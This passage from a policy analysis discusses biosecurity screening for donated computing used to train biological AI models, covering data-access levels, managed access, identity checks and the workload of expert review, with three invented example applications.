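A computing provider would have to ask the level of a project's data and confirm that the team had permission to use it. At levels 3 and 4, it would also need a trusted research environment, a secure system where scientists can run their code on the data but can't take the data out. The provider would block incoming internet connections, control what software people installed and check every output before it left the system.

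England's OpenSAFELY already gives researchers access to health records in this way, but the paper suggests that training a large AI model may require special clusters or partnerships with big cloud companies. It proposes that Congress fund a shared platform so that small laboratories can afford to comply.

The paper recommends that if a team trains a model on highly hazardous data, the weights should stay inside the secure environment. This would conflict with the open-release rules of CZI's 2025 call and the NAIRR pilot, so a donor with such rules that adopted the paper's data levels would need a written exception for projects near the top of the scale.

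The framework covers only newly created data, so a team could still use viral sequences that are already public. It also assumes that measurements of what viruses do are especially important for giving models dangerous abilities. According to the paper, the framework would need revision if models could learn enough from sequences alone. It would lift restrictions for pathogens causing a serious outbreak, when fast sharing could save lives.

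Jassi Pannu, a contributor to the paper, disclosed funding and consulting fees from CZI. The paper says no funder influenced the research, but the connection suggests that CZI had access to this kind of expertise.

### Managed access and the cost of hosting

NTI classifies finished tools into four levels by their potential for misuse. Anyone could download a level 1 model. At level 2, the developer would confirm a user's identity and affiliation, perhaps through an institutional email address. Level 3 users would also have to show a link to the scientific community and a reason for wanting the model, and level 4 users would need a documented project. If people used the model through a hosted service without receiving the weights, the developer could apply the checks from one level down.

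NTI asks funders to give developers who manage access properly free or cheap computing to host their models. Small organisations told NTI that hosting and legal fees were an obstacle. Under this proposal, a donor such as Biohub or a cloud company would extend some grants beyond the training run. The donor would have to estimate a model's risk level before making the award, because a hosted service can cost money for years after the research ends.

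The larger US national laboratories are confident they could host even very large models, but one person NTI interviewed warned that foreign scientists might find it hard to use a platform run by the US government. A foundation or an international research organisation might gain their trust more easily.

Rivera considers managed access the wrong choice for current biological design tools because experts haven't agreed on which abilities are dangerous, academic groups can't afford the service, and restrictions make it harder for others to improve a model. But the white paper recommends that the Department of Energy build hosting systems for riskier models that may arrive soon. So there is some agreement that public money should pay for secure hosting, even among people who disagree about whether any model needs it yet.

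### Identity checks through universities

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a system modelled on banks, which verify customers and then watch for suspicious transactions. A scientist who wanted to use a biological AI tool would apply through a university or other research institution, which would vouch for the person and the purpose. The company hosting the tool would check the tool's outputs for signs of danger and watch for changes in users' behaviour. For example, if a user who claimed to study mitochondria started generating sequences similar to a virus's, a human reviewer would ask why.

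Only part of this would work for donated GPUs. A donor could ask the university to confirm the project's purpose, check applicants against government sanctions lists and require the university to report changes. CZI already made universities sign an agreement, so it could have added a sentence on biosecurity with almost no extra work. But a cloud company normally can't see what a customer's model produces, so it couldn't screen the outputs.

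The proposal depends on penalties for misuse. A university that repeatedly vouched for people who misused a tool could lose access for all its staff, and companies would share lists of the users they had banned. Sharing these lists would make it harder for a rejected applicant to go straight to another provider. It could also seriously harm someone wrongly accused, and the proposal leaves the details of appeals to each company.

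Feldman and colleagues think NIH, NSF and the Department of Energy could probably make such checks a condition of their awards without a new law. They accept that identity checks can't control an open model. They also accept that a state could set up a front institution, or a genuine scientist could misuse access slowly. For donated computing, misuse by genuine scientists is the most important of these weaknesses, because nearly all applicants are genuine scientists.

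### Which projects should get a full review

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposes examining a model if its developers claim it has a dangerous ability, if they trained it on highly sensitive data, or if training took more than 1e23 FLOP. A donor could learn all of this from an application. The center considers the compute threshold temporary, says officials should revise it as technology improves, and warns against using compute alone.

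Rivera would drop the size limit. The EBRC white paper recommends that the White House write a narrow definition of risky computational research on pathogens, then require a university review before any federal award, a plan to reduce the risks, and tests before release. The July 2026 federal policy instead exempted nearly all purely computational work. If someone wrote the definition, a donor could still adopt it voluntarily.

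Rivera also suggests that NAIRR Secure, the part of the pilot meant for sensitive data, copy the "passport" used by All of Us, an NIH programme that combines genetic and medical records. A university takes responsibility for its researchers, who complete training, pass an exam and agree to a code of conduct. They do this once, then write a short description of each new project. The pilot's operator would have to keep a register of approved people and check the descriptions. NSF funded Rivera's work, though the white paper doesn't speak for the agency.

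*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), from Harvard University's Belfer Center, sets out a strategy that combines prevention with detecting outbreaks, tracing attacks to their source, responding and recovering. It treats biological data, AI tools and DNA orders as separate parts of prevention. A computing provider could support this strategy by screening projects and keeping records of who trained which model, since those records might help investigators after an attack.

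### Three invented applications

Suppose three university teams apply to the same donor. The first wants to model how human cells respond to drugs, using public measurements of gene activity. The second plans to train a general protein model on public sequences from all forms of life. The third wants to predict how changes in a virus affect vaccine protection, using new laboratory results. All three teams are honest and hope to publish their weights.

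The donor adds six questions to its ordinary form and already knows how much computing each team wants.

| Question | Human cell model | General protein model | Predictor of virus properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing requested | 96 GPUs for six months (6e23 FLOP) | 64 GPUs for 90 days (2e23 FLOP) | $5,000 in credits (2.4e21 FLOP) |
| What will the model predict or design? | Responses of human cells to drugs | Protein structures and functions | Effects of viral changes on vaccine protection |
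| Will you train on data from viruses that infect people, animals or plants? | No | Yes, public sequences | Yes |
| Do the data include measurements of what those viruses do? | No | No | Yes |
| Are any of the data new or unpublished? | No | No | Yes |
| How will you release the model? | Open weights | Open weights | Open weights |
| Has anyone reviewed the project for biosecurity? | No | No | Yes, but only the laboratory work |
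| Decision | Approve | Ask about viral data and release | Send to expert review |

The cell model needs no further review unless the team changes its data. A careful provider would use the application form to tell applicants to report such a change, because a later dataset from infected cells might need another review.

The protein model is harder to classify. NTI gives a very similar model as an example of level 2, provided nobody has tested its predictions in the laboratory. It would share the full model only with identifiable users. A staff member could ask whether the team needs the viral sequences and whether it would accept a simple registration page for downloads. If the team also planned to design and test new proteins, the donor might send the project to the experts.

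The virus model should go to review even though it would use only about 1/250 of the computing requested for the cell model. Its data could fall under level 3 or 4 of the data framework, depending on the virus and the measurements. The experts would ask how accurate the model is likely to be, whether less sensitive data would do, and who needs the weights. They might well approve it on condition that the team offers it to vaccine researchers through a hosted service that the donor pays for.

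Other rules would sort the same projects differently. Rivera's narrow definition would probably cover only the virus model. The size limit from Johns Hopkins would also cover the protein model, and perhaps the cell model, depending on whether it applied to measurements of gene activity. Reviewers would then spend much of their time on projects that few people find worrying.

An attacker could lie on the form, but if the donor found out, it would have a written false statement as grounds for stopping the run.

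### The reviewers' workload

The NAIRR pilot offers the best basis for an estimate. It supported more than 800 projects between January 2024 and September 2026, or roughly 300 a year. Biology made up one in 12 of the projects featured on its website and four in ten of the company-supported projects counted earlier. Applying those shares to the whole pilot gives 25 to 120 biology projects a year.

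Suppose a staff member spends ten minutes on each form, and one project in ten goes to two experts who each spend four hours on it. These figures are assumptions, as no programme appears to have published its own. One in ten is probably too high, because only 38 of the 1,009 models with known training data in Epoch AI's survey used GISAID, the influenza and coronavirus database. Counting models trained on other pathogen datasets would raise the share somewhat.

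| | 25 biology projects a year | 120 biology projects a year |
|---|---|---|
| Reading forms | 4 hours | 20 hours |
| Expert reviews | 2 or 3 | 12 |
| Expert time | About 20 hours | 96 hours |
| Total | About 24 hours | 116 hours |

Even the higher total is about three weeks of one person's work, spread over a year. If a quarter of the 120 projects needed expert review, the total would rise to 260 hours, or six and a half weeks. The estimate assumes that staff screen only projects that have already passed scientific review. Screening every application, negotiating conditions and hearing appeals would all add time.

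A cluster like CZI's would need less review time. If it supported ten projects a year, two experts could each spend four hours on every project, for a total of 80 hours. There appears to be no public count of research awards from AWS or Google, so their workload is hard to estimate. Anthropic already assesses every application for its science credits, which suggests that a company can manage this step.

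Delay could be a bigger burden than the hours spent on review. The NAIRR pilot's three-month limit for full research requests leaves time for expert review, but finding two qualified reviewers within the two weeks allowed for start-up projects could be difficult. The pilot could let most start-up projects begin on time, hold back only the few that need review, and give the experts a fixed deadline to reply.
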